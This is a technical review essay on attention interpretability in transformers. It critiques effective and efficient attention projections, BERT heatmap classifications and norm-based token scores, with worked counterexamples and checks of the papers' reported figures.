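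One difficulty with their choice is that effective attention changes when a constant is added to every value, even though this shifts the output of every valid row equally. If we add 1 to every value in the three-token example, so that the values are 1, 2 and 3, every valid row's output rises by exactly 1, and the same sets of valid weights remain interchangeable. But effective attention for (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) goes from (0, 0.22, 0.44) to (0.15, 0.30, 0.45), so token 1 is no longer at zero. This matters in practice for BERT, whose value layers add a learned constant vector to every token's value. Naim and Asher set this vector to zero in their derivation, but an actual calculation has to include it because it is part of the values the head averages, and it then affects every effective weight. Including the column of ones, as they do for efficient attention, removes the dependence.

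### One choice among many

Brunner and colleagues describe effective attention as the part of the weights "that actually affects the model output". The null space itself is well defined, but the part that remains after removing it depends on how we remove it. The weights (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) can lose a null-space vector in many ways:

| What we keep | Null-space vector removed | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.22, 0.44) | (0.2, 0.28, −0.14) | smallest sum of squares |
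| (0, 0, 0.55) | (0.2, 0.5, −0.25) | smallest sum of absolute values |
| (0, 1.1, 0) | (0.2, −0.6, 0.3) | everything on token 2 |

All three remainders give the output 1.1, and each depends only on the output and T, so they are equally identifiable in Brunner and colleagues' sense. But one puts all the weight on token 3 and another all of it on token 2, so a heatmap of "the part that matters" could highlight either token.

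Perpendicular projection is convenient for the analyst because it has a simple formula, always gives a single answer and treats all tokens by the same rule. It is also linear, so averaging the effective rows of several reading tokens gives the same result as projecting the average of their raw rows, as long as they attend to the same tokens. The absolute-value rule has no such formula and is not linear, and for two identical tokens it allows any non-negative split between them. However, the transformer's computation never uses the length of a row of weights, so it provides no reason to prefer the shortest one.

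Two rows have the same effective attention exactly when they have the same output, whichever rule we use to pick the representative, but comparing the outputs directly is easier. The choice of rule matters when someone reads the individual entries as the importance of individual tokens, as people do with heatmaps. Brunner and colleagues called their formulation a base version and left others to later research, including one that would keep every row a valid set of attention weights.

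## Projections that try to keep the weights a probability distribution

A raw heatmap is easy to read because each row divides a total of one among the tokens. A weight of 0.3 means that three tenths of the average came from that token's value vector. Effective attention loses this meaning, since its rows can contain negative numbers and need not sum to one. Naim and Asher consider this a serious defect, arguing that people find mixtures with negative parts difficult or impossible to interpret and that probability distributions make more plausible explanations. Because a softmax can't produce a negative weight, they also deny that effective attention consists of attention weights, and they call its rows "unknown objects".

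Brunner and colleagues rejected using the smallest-norm row that gives the same output and still sums to one. This row is no longer orthogonal to the null space of T, so it again contains a part with no effect on the output.

### Adding a column of ones

Naim and Asher take up this remedy under the name efficient attention. They add a column of ones to T, as in the proof of non-identifiability, and remove from each row of weights its projection onto the null space of [T, **1**]. Call the removed part z. Since z[T, **1**] = 0, we have zT = 0, so removing z preserves the output, and z's entries sum to zero, so removing it preserves the row's sum. With the pseudoinverse, the result is

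$$a^{\text{eff}} = a\,[T, \mathbf{1}]\,[T, \mathbf{1}]^{+} = (o,\ 1)\,[T, \mathbf{1}]^{+}$$

The last expression contains the head's output o but not the weights, so all valid rows with the same output have the same efficient attention.

In the three-token example, the null space of [T, **1**] consists of the multiples of (1, −2, 1). For the weights (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), the projection gives

$$(0.2,\ 0.5,\ 0.3) + \tfrac{1}{12}(1,\ -2,\ 1) = (0.283,\ 0.333,\ 0.383)$$

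This row sums to one and gives the output 0.333 + 2·0.383 = 1.1, as before. Every other valid row with the output 1.1 projects to the same three numbers.

Efficient attention handles two simple cases better than effective attention does. If the rows of [T, **1**] are linearly independent, the null space contains only zero and the projection changes nothing. Efficient attention therefore keeps both weights in the earlier two-token case, where effective attention discards the first. Efficient attention also leaves uniform weights unchanged, because they are a multiple of the column of ones, which is perpendicular to the null space. Effective attention turns the uniform row of the three-token example into (0, 0.2, 0.4).

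The objection that Brunner and colleagues raised still applies, and the algebra shows what the extra part is. Let w be the part of the column of ones that lies in the null space of T, and let s be the sum of a row of effective attention. Then, as long as w isn't zero,

$$a^{\text{eff}} = a^{\perp} + \frac{1-s}{|w|^2}\,w$$

In the example, w is (1, 0.4, −0.2), which contributes 0.4 − 2·0.2 = 0 to the output. Efficient attention is effective attention plus the multiple of w that brings the sum of the weights to one. Token 1 has the value zero and can't affect the output, but it gets an efficient weight of 0.283, all of it from w. Naim and Asher write that efficient weights lie inside the space of effective attention, but the space of efficient attention contains the space of effective attention, because efficient attention removes less from the original weights.

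### The claim that no weight is negative

A row that sums to one is a probability distribution only if none of its entries is negative. The three-token example shows that efficient attention can have negative entries, although Naim and Asher claim to prove that it never does.

Suppose the head computes the weights (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), which a softmax can easily produce. The output is 0.03. The inner product of this row with (1, −2, 1) is 0.97, and the squared length of (1, −2, 1) is 6, so the projection subtracts 0.97/6, or about 0.162, times that vector:

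$$(0.98,\ 0.01,\ 0.01) = (0.818,\ 0.333,\ -0.152) + (0.162,\ -0.323,\ 0.162)$$

The efficient row sums to one and gives the output 0.333 − 2·0.152 = 0.03, but its third entry is negative.

The second entry is also misleading. Token 2 has the value 1, so a valid row with an output of 0.03 can give it a weight of at most 0.03, but efficient attention gives it 0.333. Setting the negative entry to zero and rescaling the row doesn't fix this, because the resulting row, (0.711, 0.289, 0), has an output of 0.289 instead of 0.03.

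The proof is by induction on the number of tokens. It assumes that the original weights are positive, the efficient part sums to one, the removed part sums to zero, and the two parts are perpendicular. The argument is correct for two tokens, because the removed part must be a multiple of (1, −1), and the only row perpendicular to it that sums to one is (0.5, 0.5).

The proof goes from n tokens to n + 1 by writing the last entry of each part in terms of the others and applying the result for n tokens to the remaining entries. But these entries no longer satisfy that result's assumptions. In the counterexample, dropping the last entry leaves (0.818, 0.333) and (0.162, −0.323). The first pair sums to 1.152 instead of 1, the second sums to −0.162 instead of 0, and their inner product is 0.025 instead of 0, so the result for two tokens does not apply to them.

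Merging the last two entries into one would keep both sums correct, but the parts would still not be perpendicular. No other proof of the claim can work, because the three-token row is a counterexample that satisfies every assumption for n = 3.

### When negative weights appear

If V has enough independent columns, a single entry of efficient attention is

$$a^{\text{eff}}_j = \frac{1}{n} + (o - \bar v)\,C^{-1}(v_j - \bar v)^{\top}, \qquad C = \sum_{l}(v_l - \bar v)^{\top}(v_l - \bar v)$$

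Here v̄ is the unweighted average of the value vectors, and o is the head's output before the output projection. Each token starts with weight 1/n and gains or loses weight depending on whether its value lies on the same side of the average as the output. Negative weights appear when the output is far from the average.

In the three-token example the formula becomes 1/3 + (o − 1)(v_j − 1)/2. Token 2 always gets 1/3, and all three entries are non-negative only when the output lies between 1/3 and 5/3. Outputs outside that range come from rows that strongly favour token 1 or token 3, so the projection tends to give negative entries on selective rows, whose heatmaps would interest an analyst most.

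The same failure occurs with higher-dimensional values. Suppose that, for some text, the projection never gave a negative weight. Its matrix P would then have non-negative entries and rows that sum to one, like the transition probabilities of a random walk between tokens. Projecting twice is the same as projecting once, so the walk would reach its final distribution after one step. Because P is symmetric, that distribution would be uniform within each group of connected tokens. P could therefore only average weights within groups, which would preserve every output only if all the tokens in each group had the same value vector.

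In a text with no repeated value vectors, no group would then have more than one token, and P would leave every row unchanged. But P must change some rows when the text has more than d_v + 1 tokens, so every such text has some softmax rows with negative efficient weights.

Many entries can be negative. When a 64-dimensional head puts nearly all its weight on one token of a 512-token text, efficient attention spreads most of that weight over the other 511 tokens, much as effective attention does. The entries for those tokens average 0.0017 but typically differ from that average by about 0.015, so if they are scattered roughly symmetrically around it, a little under half of them are negative.

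There seems to be no published correction. The French open archive HAL lists one version of Naim and Asher's paper, deposited in December 2024. Their later paper, *Analyzing limits for in-context learning* (2025), is on a different subject, how far transformers can generalise from examples in their input. The parts of the earlier paper that don't depend on signs still hold. Efficient attention preserves the output and the sum, and is the same for all valid rows with the same output.

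### Requiring a valid row

To get a probability distribution, we have to constrain the weights to be non-negative. We can choose the row with the smallest sum of squares among all non-negative rows that sum to one and give the head's output. This row always exists and is unique, and it is the same for all equivalent rows because the candidates depend only on the output and T. It is also the valid row closest to effective attention, so the two are equal whenever effective attention has no negative entry.

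| Representative | Raw weights (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), output 0.03 | Raw weights (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), output 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective attention | (0, 0.006, 0.012) | (0, 0.22, 0.44) |
| Efficient attention | (0.818, 0.333, −0.152) | (0.283, 0.333, 0.383) |
| Smallest-norm valid row | (0.97, 0.03, 0) | (0.283, 0.333, 0.383) |
| Valid row with the greatest entropy | (0.971, 0.028, 0.001) | (0.285, 0.331, 0.385) |

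For the first set of weights, the two valid rows look much like the original. Effective attention gives token 1 zero weight and ranks token 3 highest, though the head gave token 3 only 1% of its attention. For the second set, every method changes the highest-ranked token from token 2 to token 3.

The last row of the table uses entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution is spread, in place of the sum of squares. Its entries are always positive, so a softmax could produce them. The two valid rows differ, so the constraint still leaves a choice of rule.

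The smallest-norm valid row can at least be interpreted as the most even attention pattern that would have given the output, because among rows that sum to one, a smaller sum of squares means a row closer to uniform. If this row is sharply peaked, so is every other valid row. But we cannot learn from it which tokens the head favoured beyond what the output requires, and it still contains a part in the null space of T.

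It is also harder to compute. Non-negativity turns the projection into a quadratic program, which a solver must handle separately for each row. A 512-token text in BERT-base would require 73,728 of them, one for each reading token in each of the 144 heads, whereas effective attention needs one projection matrix per head. The projection is also no longer linear. In the three-token example, the rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) are each the only valid row for their output, so the projection leaves them unchanged. But it changes their average, (0.5, 0, 0.5), to the uniform row, which is the smallest-norm valid row with the same output, 1.

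To check how far a heatmap can be trusted, we can calculate the smallest and largest weight each token can have in any valid row with the same output, without picking one row as the representative. This takes two linear programs per token. As found earlier, the weight on token 1 can range from 0.97 to 0.985 when the output is 0.03, and from 0 to 0.45 when the output is 1.1, so the first heatmap is reliable and the second isn't.

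### Experiments on text classifiers

Naim and Asher tested efficient attention on four datasets: IMDB film reviews, SST film-review sentences, AG News articles and 20 Newsgroups posts. They reused Wiegreffe and Pinter's models, which have an encoder (a recurrent or feed-forward network), a single attention layer and a classifier. Each text gets only one row of weights. They say they lacked the space to test more modern transformers.

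For most of these texts the projection had little or nothing to remove. The encoder's hidden states take the place of T, and in the models of Jain and Wallace, whose settings Wiegreffe and Pinter kept, the recurrent encoder has a hidden size of 128. The theorem guarantees a null space only for texts of at least 130 tokens, or 258 if each state combines 128 numbers from each reading direction. The average text has 19 tokens in SST, 36 in AG News, 115 in 20 Newsgroups and 179 in IMDB. When the hidden states of a short text are linearly independent, efficient attention is the same as the original attention.

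Naim and Asher first replaced the original weights with the efficient ones and compared the predictions. The projection preserves the classifier's input, so the predictions must agree exactly, and the experiment can only check the calculation. The root-mean-square difference between predictions, which are numbers between 0 and 1, was 0.02 to 0.03. Naim and Asher attribute this to errors in calculating the projection. Rounding in a numerically stable calculation would leave differences thousands of times smaller, so the code probably lost accuracy somewhere or removed parts of the weights that did affect the output.

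**Changing the weights.** To show that different efficient attention leads to different predictions, they compared each row a with 1 − a, subtracting every weight from one. The new row is not an attention pattern. Over 179 tokens its entries sum to 178, so the classifier receives a vector on a completely different scale from those it was trained on. They measured the distance between the two efficient rows with the Wasserstein distance, which is the least average amount by which one must move the values of one list to turn it into the other. A row over n tokens averages 1/n and its counterpart averages 1 − 1/n, so the distance should come out near 1 − 2/n whatever the head attends to:

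| Dataset | Average tokens, n | 1 − 2/n | Reported distance between efficient rows | Reported distance between predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 179 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.13 |
| AG News | 36 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| SST | 19 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.16 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 115 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.18 |

The reported distances between rows reflect little more than the length of the texts. The predictions did change, but this gives no information about what happens when a head shifts its attention from some tokens to others.

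The remaining experiment concerns the dispute over whether attention explains predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter had trained adversarial models to make nearly the same predictions as the originals with different attention weights. Naim and Asher projected both sets of weights and reported that the resulting efficient versions were nearly identical.

The theory doesn't predict this. Two rows of weights share their efficient attention if they give the same *output vector* from the same T, whereas the adversarial models match only the final prediction, a single number in these tasks. Suppose three tokens have the values (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the classifier reads only the first coordinate. The weights (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5, 0.5) lead to the same prediction, but their outputs are (0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.5). With so few tokens, the projection leaves both rows unchanged, so their efficient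 attention differs. The adversary is also trained separately, so it has its own hidden states and therefore its own T.

Nor do the measurements show near-identity. The Wasserstein distances look tiny, but two non-negative rows over n tokens can't be more than 2/n apart by this measure. Averaging 2/n over the texts gives one minus the row distances in the previous table, which supplies a rough ceiling:

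| Dataset | Wasserstein distance, original to adversarial | Approximate ceiling | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.0047 | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| AG News | 0.0066 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| SST | 0.0288 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.0236 | 0.03 | 0.70 |

The Wasserstein distance between two lists of numbers also ignores their order, so swapping the weights of two tokens would not change it. The last column, from the paper's appendix, compares rows token by token, dividing the length of the difference between two rows by the sum of the rows' lengths. Identical rows score 0, and two rows of equal length that attend to entirely different tokens score 0.71. On 20 Newsgroups, the efficient rows scored about 0.71. Naim and Asher attribute the poor match there to the small dataset, which they say makes the adversarial training less effective.

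The calculation errors matter here too. On IMDB, projecting the adversarial weights changed the predictions by 0.07 (root mean square), more than the 0.03 difference between the original and adversarial predictions before any projection.

The choice of tasks would have limited the conclusions even with exact arithmetic. Wiegreffe and Pinter had also trained their classifiers with uniform weights instead of learned ones. The F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News and from 0.942 to 0.934 on 20 Newsgroups. They dropped both datasets from their later experiments, because a model that hardly needs attention can't be used to test whether attention explains its predictions. Naim and Asher grant that attention may play no causal role in tasks that need little context, and suggest that uniform weights do well because efficient weights are nearly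 uniform. This can't be the reason on short texts with linearly independent hidden states, where the projection leaves the learned weights unchanged.

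## Raw and effective attention compared in BERT

For most of the texts in Naim and Asher's experiments, the projection removed nothing. BERT is a better place to look for a difference between raw and effective attention, because its inputs can be long enough to create a null space. Brunner and colleagues compared the two in BERT on Wikipedia text, and Sun and Marasović did so on five language-understanding tasks in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*. Both found that the separator token, [SEP], has far less effective attention than raw attention. They disagree about the classification token, [CLS], and some of Sun and Marasović's figures are hard to reconcile with the theorem.

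### Wikipedia text of up to 128 tokens

Brunner and colleagues calculated the correlation between raw and effective attention at each text length, using Clark and colleagues' Wikipedia samples of at most 128 tokens. Below 64 tokens the correlation is 1, so the projection removes nothing. Above that, it falls as the text gets longer. They take this as a reason to doubt attention-based explanations in models that process 512 or 1,000 tokens at a time.

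Much of the fall in correlation follows from counting dimensions. If a row of weights had no particular relation to the value vectors, the projection would keep about 64/n of its squared length on average. The cosine similarity between the raw and effective rows, which is close to their correlation when a few weights dominate, would then be about √(64/n). This gives 0.82 at 96 tokens, 0.71 at 128 and 0.35 at 512. The falling correlation therefore confirms that the null space grows with length, but it doesn't show whether the removed part would have been misleading.

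Clark and colleagues found that, on average, [CLS] attracts the most attention in BERT's early layers, [SEP] in the middle layers, and periods and commas in the last ones. In effective attention, the middle-layer peak on [SEP] and a sharp peak on punctuation between layers 10 and 12 disappear, and periods and commas generally get more weight than either special token. Brunner and colleagues redrew Clark and colleagues' plot of the attention that other tokens give to [SEP] and found that most of that attention lay in the null space.

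Clark and colleagues had already suggested, from gradients, that attending to [SEP] is usually a "no-op", which a head does when its function does not apply. Gradients and effective attention both indicate that the weight on [SEP] adds little to the output, although it still leaves less weight for the other tokens.

Effective weights, unlike raw weights, can be negative, so positive and negative values can cancel in these averages over many texts. An average near zero for [SEP] could therefore mean that its effective weights are small, or that they are sizeable but vary in sign. Averaging absolute values would separate the two cases, but Brunner and colleagues give only the plain average.

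### One head on the "military brats" passage

Brunner and colleagues also examined one head in layer 4 on a passage of roughly 120 tokens about "military brats", the children of people in the armed forces. The raw weights fall mostly on [CLS], [SEP] and tokens close to the attending token. In effective attention, the weights on [CLS] and [SEP] disappear and the rest are spread more evenly, though they are still larger for nearby tokens.

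The largest effective weight away from the diagonal links the verb *make*, in "might make them less likely to attract attention", to a different *them* 48 tokens earlier. Both pronouns refer to the military brats, so Brunner and colleagues suggest that the null-space part of the raw weights had hidden a meaningful connection. They caution against extrapolating from a single example.

The projection alone could have produced this link. In the later sentence, *make* is directly followed by another *them*, which lies close to the diagonal, where the raw weights are large. The two occurrences of *them* probably still have similar value vectors in layer 4, so the projection would move part of the weight on the nearby one to the distant one. The raw weight on the distant *them* would help decide whether this happened, because a tiny weight would mean that the link comes from the projection.

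An example in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* raises the same doubt. For one head on one pair of sentences, raw attention is mostly on [SEP], while effective attention highlights every mention of *antibiotics*, a noun that the adjective *new* modifies. Sun and Marasović present this as a linguistic feature that raw attention obscured. But for the same reason, the projection will tend to highlight every mention of a word whenever it highlights one.

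### Sorting heatmaps by shape

Sun and Marasović went beyond single examples with a method from Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, who had sorted BERT's heatmaps into five shapes:

- Vertical: most reading tokens attend to the same few tokens, almost always [CLS] and [SEP].
- Diagonal: each token attends to the previous or next one.
- Vertical + diagonal: a mixture of the two.
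- Block: tokens attend within their own sentence, in inputs that contain two sentences.
- Heterogeneous: everything else.

Kovaleva and colleagues labelled about 400 heatmaps by hand and used them to train an image classifier that reached an F1 score of 0.86. They treated the heterogeneous share as an upper limit on how many heads might capture linguistic structure beyond neighbouring words and separators.

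Sun and Marasović fine-tuned BERT-base separately on five tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of English language-understanding tests. In RTE the model judges whether one text implies another, in MRPC whether two sentences are paraphrases, and in QNLI whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. In STS-B it rates how similar two sentences are, and in SST-2 it classifies the sentiment of a single sentence from a film review. They trained with raw attention, substituted effective attention at test time, and ran Kovaleva and colleagues' classifier on 1,000 randomly chosen heatmaps per task. The table gives the percentage of heatmaps in each category:

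| Task | Attention | Vertical | Vertical + diagonal | Diagonal | Block | Heterogeneous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | raw | 27.9 | 15.2 | 7.4 | 4.5 | 45.1 |
| | effective | 11.5 | 2.8 | 12.8 | 32.6 | 40.3 |
| MRPC | raw | 31.8 | 14.9 | 10.2 | 3.4 | 39.8 |
| | effective | 13.0 | 3.6 | 17.4 | 25.5 | 40.4 |
| QNLI | raw | 27.9 | 15.2 | 7.4 | 4.7 | 45.1 |
| | effective | 5.1 | 3.4 | 15.8 | 29.3 | 46.4 |
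| SST-2 | raw | 17.6 | 0.0 | 6.1 | 38.5 | 37.8 |
| | effective | 14.6 | 0.8 | 11.5 | 33.8 | 39.4 |
| STS-B | raw | 35.5 | 1.8 | 8.2 | 4.0 | 50.4 |
| | effective | 13.6 | 0.6 | 10.3 | 36.0 | 39.4 |

Vertical patterns become rarer in every task, and block patterns become much more common in the four tasks with two sentences. Sun and Marasović conclude that effective attention makes it easier to find the linguistic features a model uses for its task. The share of heterogeneous patterns, which they also consider likely to contain such features, does little to support this conclusion. They say this share did not change notably, but it fell by 11 points on STS-B.

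The table also contains an error. The raw rows for RTE and QNLI agree in four of their five figures, which is very unlikely for two models trained separately on different data. The QNLI row adds up to 100.3, but rounding five percentages to one decimal place can shift the total by at most 0.25. The RTE row adds up to 100.1, which rounding can explain, so the four shared figures probably belong to RTE and were copied into the QNLI row by mistake. The raw and effective rows for QNLI therefore can't be reliably compared.

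### What the classifier recognises

The classifier learned from raw heatmaps, which have no negative entries. Nobody labelled any effective heatmaps by hand, so the classifier's accuracy on them is unknown.

Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020), in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, took more care with a related measure, which multiplies each weight by the length of the token's transformed vector. They labelled 600 new heatmaps of this measure, but their classifier's F1 score was still lower on these (0.74) than on raw ones (0.81). Like Sun and Marasović, they found more diagonal patterns and fewer vertical + diagonal ones than in raw attention. However, they found fewer block patterns, whereas Sun and Marasović found several times as many.

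The classifier labeled 38.5% of the raw SST-2 heatmaps as "block", even though SST-2 inputs have no second sentence and so no sentence boundary for a token's attention to stay within. On this task, it may be responding to weights spread evenly over the text. Brunner and colleagues had observed that effective attention is more uniform than raw attention, so part of the rise in block patterns may only reflect more even weights.

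The value vectors could also produce blocks. BERT adds the same segment vector to every token of a sentence, which makes those tokens' value vectors more alike and tends to even out their effective weights. A control could replace each head's weights with random ones, project them using the same value vectors, and run the classifier on the result. If blocks still appeared, they would reflect how BERT represents sentences rather than where the head attends.

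Separate evidence suggests that BERT's early layers combine information mainly within sentences. *Telling BERT's full story* (2020) used gradients to estimate how much each input token contributes to later vectors. For heads with block-shaped attention, the blocks remained visible in these contributions, while vertical and diagonal patterns faded. The blocks did not appear beyond layer 4. Sun and Marasović report their percentages by task, not by layer, so it is unclear whether their blocks come from the same layers.

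Even a perfect classifier would only show that the shapes differ. Showing that effective attention explains the model better would require knowing which tokens or relations the model relies on, and neither comparison includes that information. Sun and Marasović recommend effective attention as "more pertinent to the model output by design". That is true of a row as a whole, but it doesn't follow that a large individual entry indicates importance.

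A head's pattern type is also a poor indicator of the head's importance to the model. Kovaleva and colleagues found two heads, out of 144, that gave unusually large weights to pairs of words in particular semantic relations. Replacing either head's weights with uniform ones did not reduce accuracy on any of their tasks. Prasanna and colleagues pruned BERT repeatedly and identified the heads that survived in every run. The correlation between surviving and having a heterogeneous pattern was 0.015 with raw attention and 0.025 with their length-weighted version.

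### Short inputs should not have changed

When an input has at most 64 tokens and its value vectors are linearly independent, effective attention equals raw attention, so the classifier must put both heatmaps in the same category. Most inputs in three of Sun and Marasović's tasks have at most 64 tokens.

MRPC is the clearest case. Brunner and colleagues used its development set in other experiments and report a range of 26 to 92 tokens with a mean of 58, but their totals of 21,723 tokens in 408 examples give a mean of 53. *Memory-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Transformers via Token Selection* (2025) reports a mean of 53.2 tokens for the training set, where three quarters of the inputs have at most 62.

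If the test inputs are about as long as the training inputs, at most about a quarter of the MRPC heatmaps could have changed. But the share in the two categories with vertical patterns fell from 46.7% to 16.6%, so at least 30% must have changed category. The discrepancy is larger for STS-B, where three quarters of the training inputs have at most 31 tokens but at least 34% of the heatmaps changed category.

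The next table sums the decreases in the categories that shrank, which gives the minimum share of heatmaps that changed category. The mean lengths are for the training sets and come from *Efficient Sequence Packing without Cross-contamination* (2021). The last column comes from Sun and Marasović's timings. The table omits QNLI because its raw-attention row contains an error.

| Task | Mean input length (tokens) | Heatmaps that changed category, at least | Extra time per input for effective attention |
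|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 67 | 34% | 0.10 s |
| MRPC | 53 | 30% | 0.10 s |
| STS-B | 28 | 34% | 0.12 s |
| SST-2 | 13 | 8% | 0.11 s |

If length were responsible, STS-B should have changed far less than RTE. Linearly dependent value vectors are an unlikely explanation, because Brunner and colleagues found a correlation of 1 between raw and effective attention for sequences below 64 tokens in the same model before fine-tuning. Dependence could explain the figures only if fine-tuning removed many directions from the value vectors, or if Sun and Marasović counted quite large singular values as zero.

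Padding is a more likely cause. Sun and Marasović set the maximum input length to 128 tokens. If the program padded every input to that length and included the padding tokens in the projection, even a 13-token sentence would have a null space. Real tokens would then make up 52% of the rows of the value matrix on RTE, 42% on MRPC, 22% on STS-B and 10% on SST-2.

Some details suggest this. Sun and Marasović's formulas use the *maximum* input length, which taken literally includes padding. Padding was also common practice. For example, *Roof-Transformer* (2021), which also used BERT on GLUE tasks, padded its inputs to 512 tokens.

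The timings are a weaker hint. *Roof-Transformer* also lists the number of examples in each development set, and Sun and Marasović's times fit these numbers much better than those of the test sets. If the times were measured on the development sets, effective attention added about 0.1 seconds per input on every task. Decomposing a matrix with 13 rows takes less arithmetic than decomposing one with 67, so equal times suggest that the matrices were the same size. But each input needs 144 decompositions, and the fixed time needed to start each one on a graphics card could hide the difference.

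Padding wouldn't necessarily change the weights on real tokens. If the dummy tokens had nearly identical value vectors, most of the null space would consist of shifts among the dummy tokens, and the real tokens would keep almost all their raw weight. Their weights would change substantially only if the dummy tokens' value vectors pointed in many different directions.

A programming error could also have caused the shift. A program that literally followed the faulty recipe in Sun and Marasović's paper, using rows of U instead of columns, would change the weights even on short inputs. It would also change the head's output and therefore the model's predictions. Sun and Marasović do not report comparing predictions before and after the substitution. Identical predictions would have ruled out this error, but not padding as the cause, because a projection that includes dummy tokens still preserves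 the output.

Sun and Marasović don't say whether they excluded padding, so the question remains open. Anyone repeating the experiment could settle it by removing the padding and using only inputs of at most 64 tokens. The raw and effective heatmaps should then be the same up to rounding.

### Separators, punctuation and the classification token

Sun and Marasović also averaged the final-layer attention weights from [CLS] to [SEP], [CLS], punctuation, nouns, pronouns and verbs over the test set. They used [CLS] because the model makes its prediction from that position. Under raw attention, [SEP] is among the two most attended types in every task except QNLI. Under effective attention, it loses this position in every task except SST-2, punctuation also gets less weight, and nouns, pronouns and verbs appear to get more.

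The rule for combining tokens of the same type favours this result. When an input contained several nouns, Sun and Marasović used the largest of their weights. Nouns usually outnumber separators, and the projection spreads small positive and negative amounts across all tokens, so the largest of many tends to be positive.

Suppose a head puts all its weight on [SEP] in a 128-token input, and the projection leaves half of that weight there. Half is the average for 64-dimensional values at this input length. The other entries would typically be about 0.04 in magnitude. If the text contained 20 nouns, the largest noun weight would be about 0.08, even though the head gave the nouns no weight. In short inputs without padding, the projection would not spread weight to other tokens in this way.

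The two groups disagree most clearly about [CLS]. In the "military brats" example, effective attention to both [CLS] and [SEP] vanished. Sun and Marasović found that [CLS] received about the same raw and effective attention. They found the same in all layers with other words as reading tokens, while [SEP] received less effective attention than raw attention. They conclude that Brunner and colleagues were right about [SEP] but wrong about [CLS].

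They suggest this is because [SEP] matters for pre-training and [CLS] only for fine-tuning on a task. But BERT's pre-training includes predicting whether one passage follows another, and Brunner and colleagues point out that this task also uses the vector at [CLS]. Fine-tuning may still matter, because all of Sun and Marasović's tasks depend on the final vector at [CLS], so the value vectors there could acquire information that the pre-trained model did not store in them. In that case, both groups could be right about their own models.

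Sun and Marasović's comparison also leaves room for doubt because they judged the similarity of raw and effective attention from coloured grids with different scales. The colours for raw attention run from 0 to 1, whereas those for effective attention run from the smallest to the largest effective weight in each task, so similar shades can represent different weights. Sun and Marasović give no numerical averages for [CLS], and they note that a norm-based analysis of Wikipedia text had found small contributions from both [CLS] and [SEP].

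The evidence is stronger that [SEP] matters less than its raw weight suggests, because it comes from Brunner and colleagues' averages, Clark and colleagues' gradients and the norm-based analysis. Sun and Marasović's measurements are consistent with this, but they would be much stronger evidence if they had excluded padding.

### Fine-tuning changes both kinds in the same layers

Finally, Sun and Marasović examined where fine-tuning changes attention by calculating the cosine similarity between each head's weights before and after fine-tuning. Using raw attention, Kovaleva and colleagues had found that the last two layers changed most on all their tasks except one, which Sun and Marasović did not use. With effective attention, the last two layers also changed most.

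Sun and Marasović regard this result as a soundness check and as further evidence that effective attention captures the features a model uses for its task. Effective attention passes the check, but raw attention does equally well, so the result is not evidence for preferring effective attention.

Raw attention depends only on the queries and keys, but effective attention also depends on the value vectors. If fine-tuning changed a head's values and left its raw weights unchanged, its raw similarity would be 1, but its effective similarity could be lower because the projection would be different. A change in effective attention therefore doesn't necessarily mean that what the head attends to has changed.

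### Newer models

All these measurements come from BERT-base, a 110-million-parameter model from 2018. No one seems to have published a repeat of either comparison on a recent language model, and the BERT figures are a poor guide to what the results would be.

The null space would be much larger for a head with 256-dimensional values on a 10,000-token text. The rough calculation for unrelated rows gives a cosine similarity of about 0.16 between that head's raw and effective attention, compared with 0.71 for BERT at 128 tokens. Most of the detail in a typical heatmap would then lie in the null space, unless trained heads concentrate their weights on tokens with unusual value vectors.

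The categories would also need revising for models that generate text from left to right. These models usually have no [CLS] token and no fixed pair of sentences to form blocks, and the mask makes their heatmaps triangular. Their vertical stripes tend to fall on the first token, and *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) lists this excess attention as one reason for caution in using attention patterns as explanations. A classifier trained on 400 BERT heatmaps would therefore be of little use for these models, and researchers would have to label new examples of both raw and effective attention before comparing them.

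## Measures that weigh attention by the value vectors, and tests that remove tokens

Neither BERT comparison included independent evidence of which tokens the model relied on. Two other lines of research bear on that question. One keeps the raw attention weights and multiplies each by properties of the token's value vector. The other removes tokens from the computation and measures how much worse the model's predictions become.

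### The length of the weighted value vector

A head's output is the sum of the vectors a_j t_j, where t_j is token j's row of T. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, scored each token by the length, or norm, of its vector in this sum:

$$\lVert a_j t_j \rVert = a_j \lVert t_j \rVert$$

A token with a large weight but a very short value vector gets a low score. The score equals the distance the head's output would move if we set that token's value vector to zero and kept the weights unchanged.

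They applied this to pre-trained BERT-base on Clark and colleagues' Wikipedia samples. Within a head, the lengths of the value vectors typically varied by about 22% around their average, and for some tokens the lengths offset the weights. The rank correlation between a token's weight and the length of its vector was −0.69 for [SEP], −0.34 for [CLS], −0.25 for periods and commas, and −0.06 for all other tokens. The first three types have large raw weights, but their weighted vectors were generally short. The [SEP] result supports Clark and colleagues' idea that a head attends to [SEP] to do nothing. The [CLS] result agrees with Brunner and colleagues' example but not with Sun and Marasović's results for fine-tuned models.

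Common words followed a similar pattern. A word's rarity had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the length of its vector and 0.06 with its attention weight. So BERT's heads take less from common words mainly because those words have short value vectors.

Kobayashi and colleagues also checked the scores against reference word alignments. In a German-to-English translation model, they paired each English word with the highest-scoring German word. In the best layer, the error rate, averaged over five training runs, was 25.0% with norms and 29.8% with raw weights. The alignment program fast_align had an error rate of 28.4%. Good alignments are evidence that the scores follow the translation, though a model could also use words outside the reference pairs.

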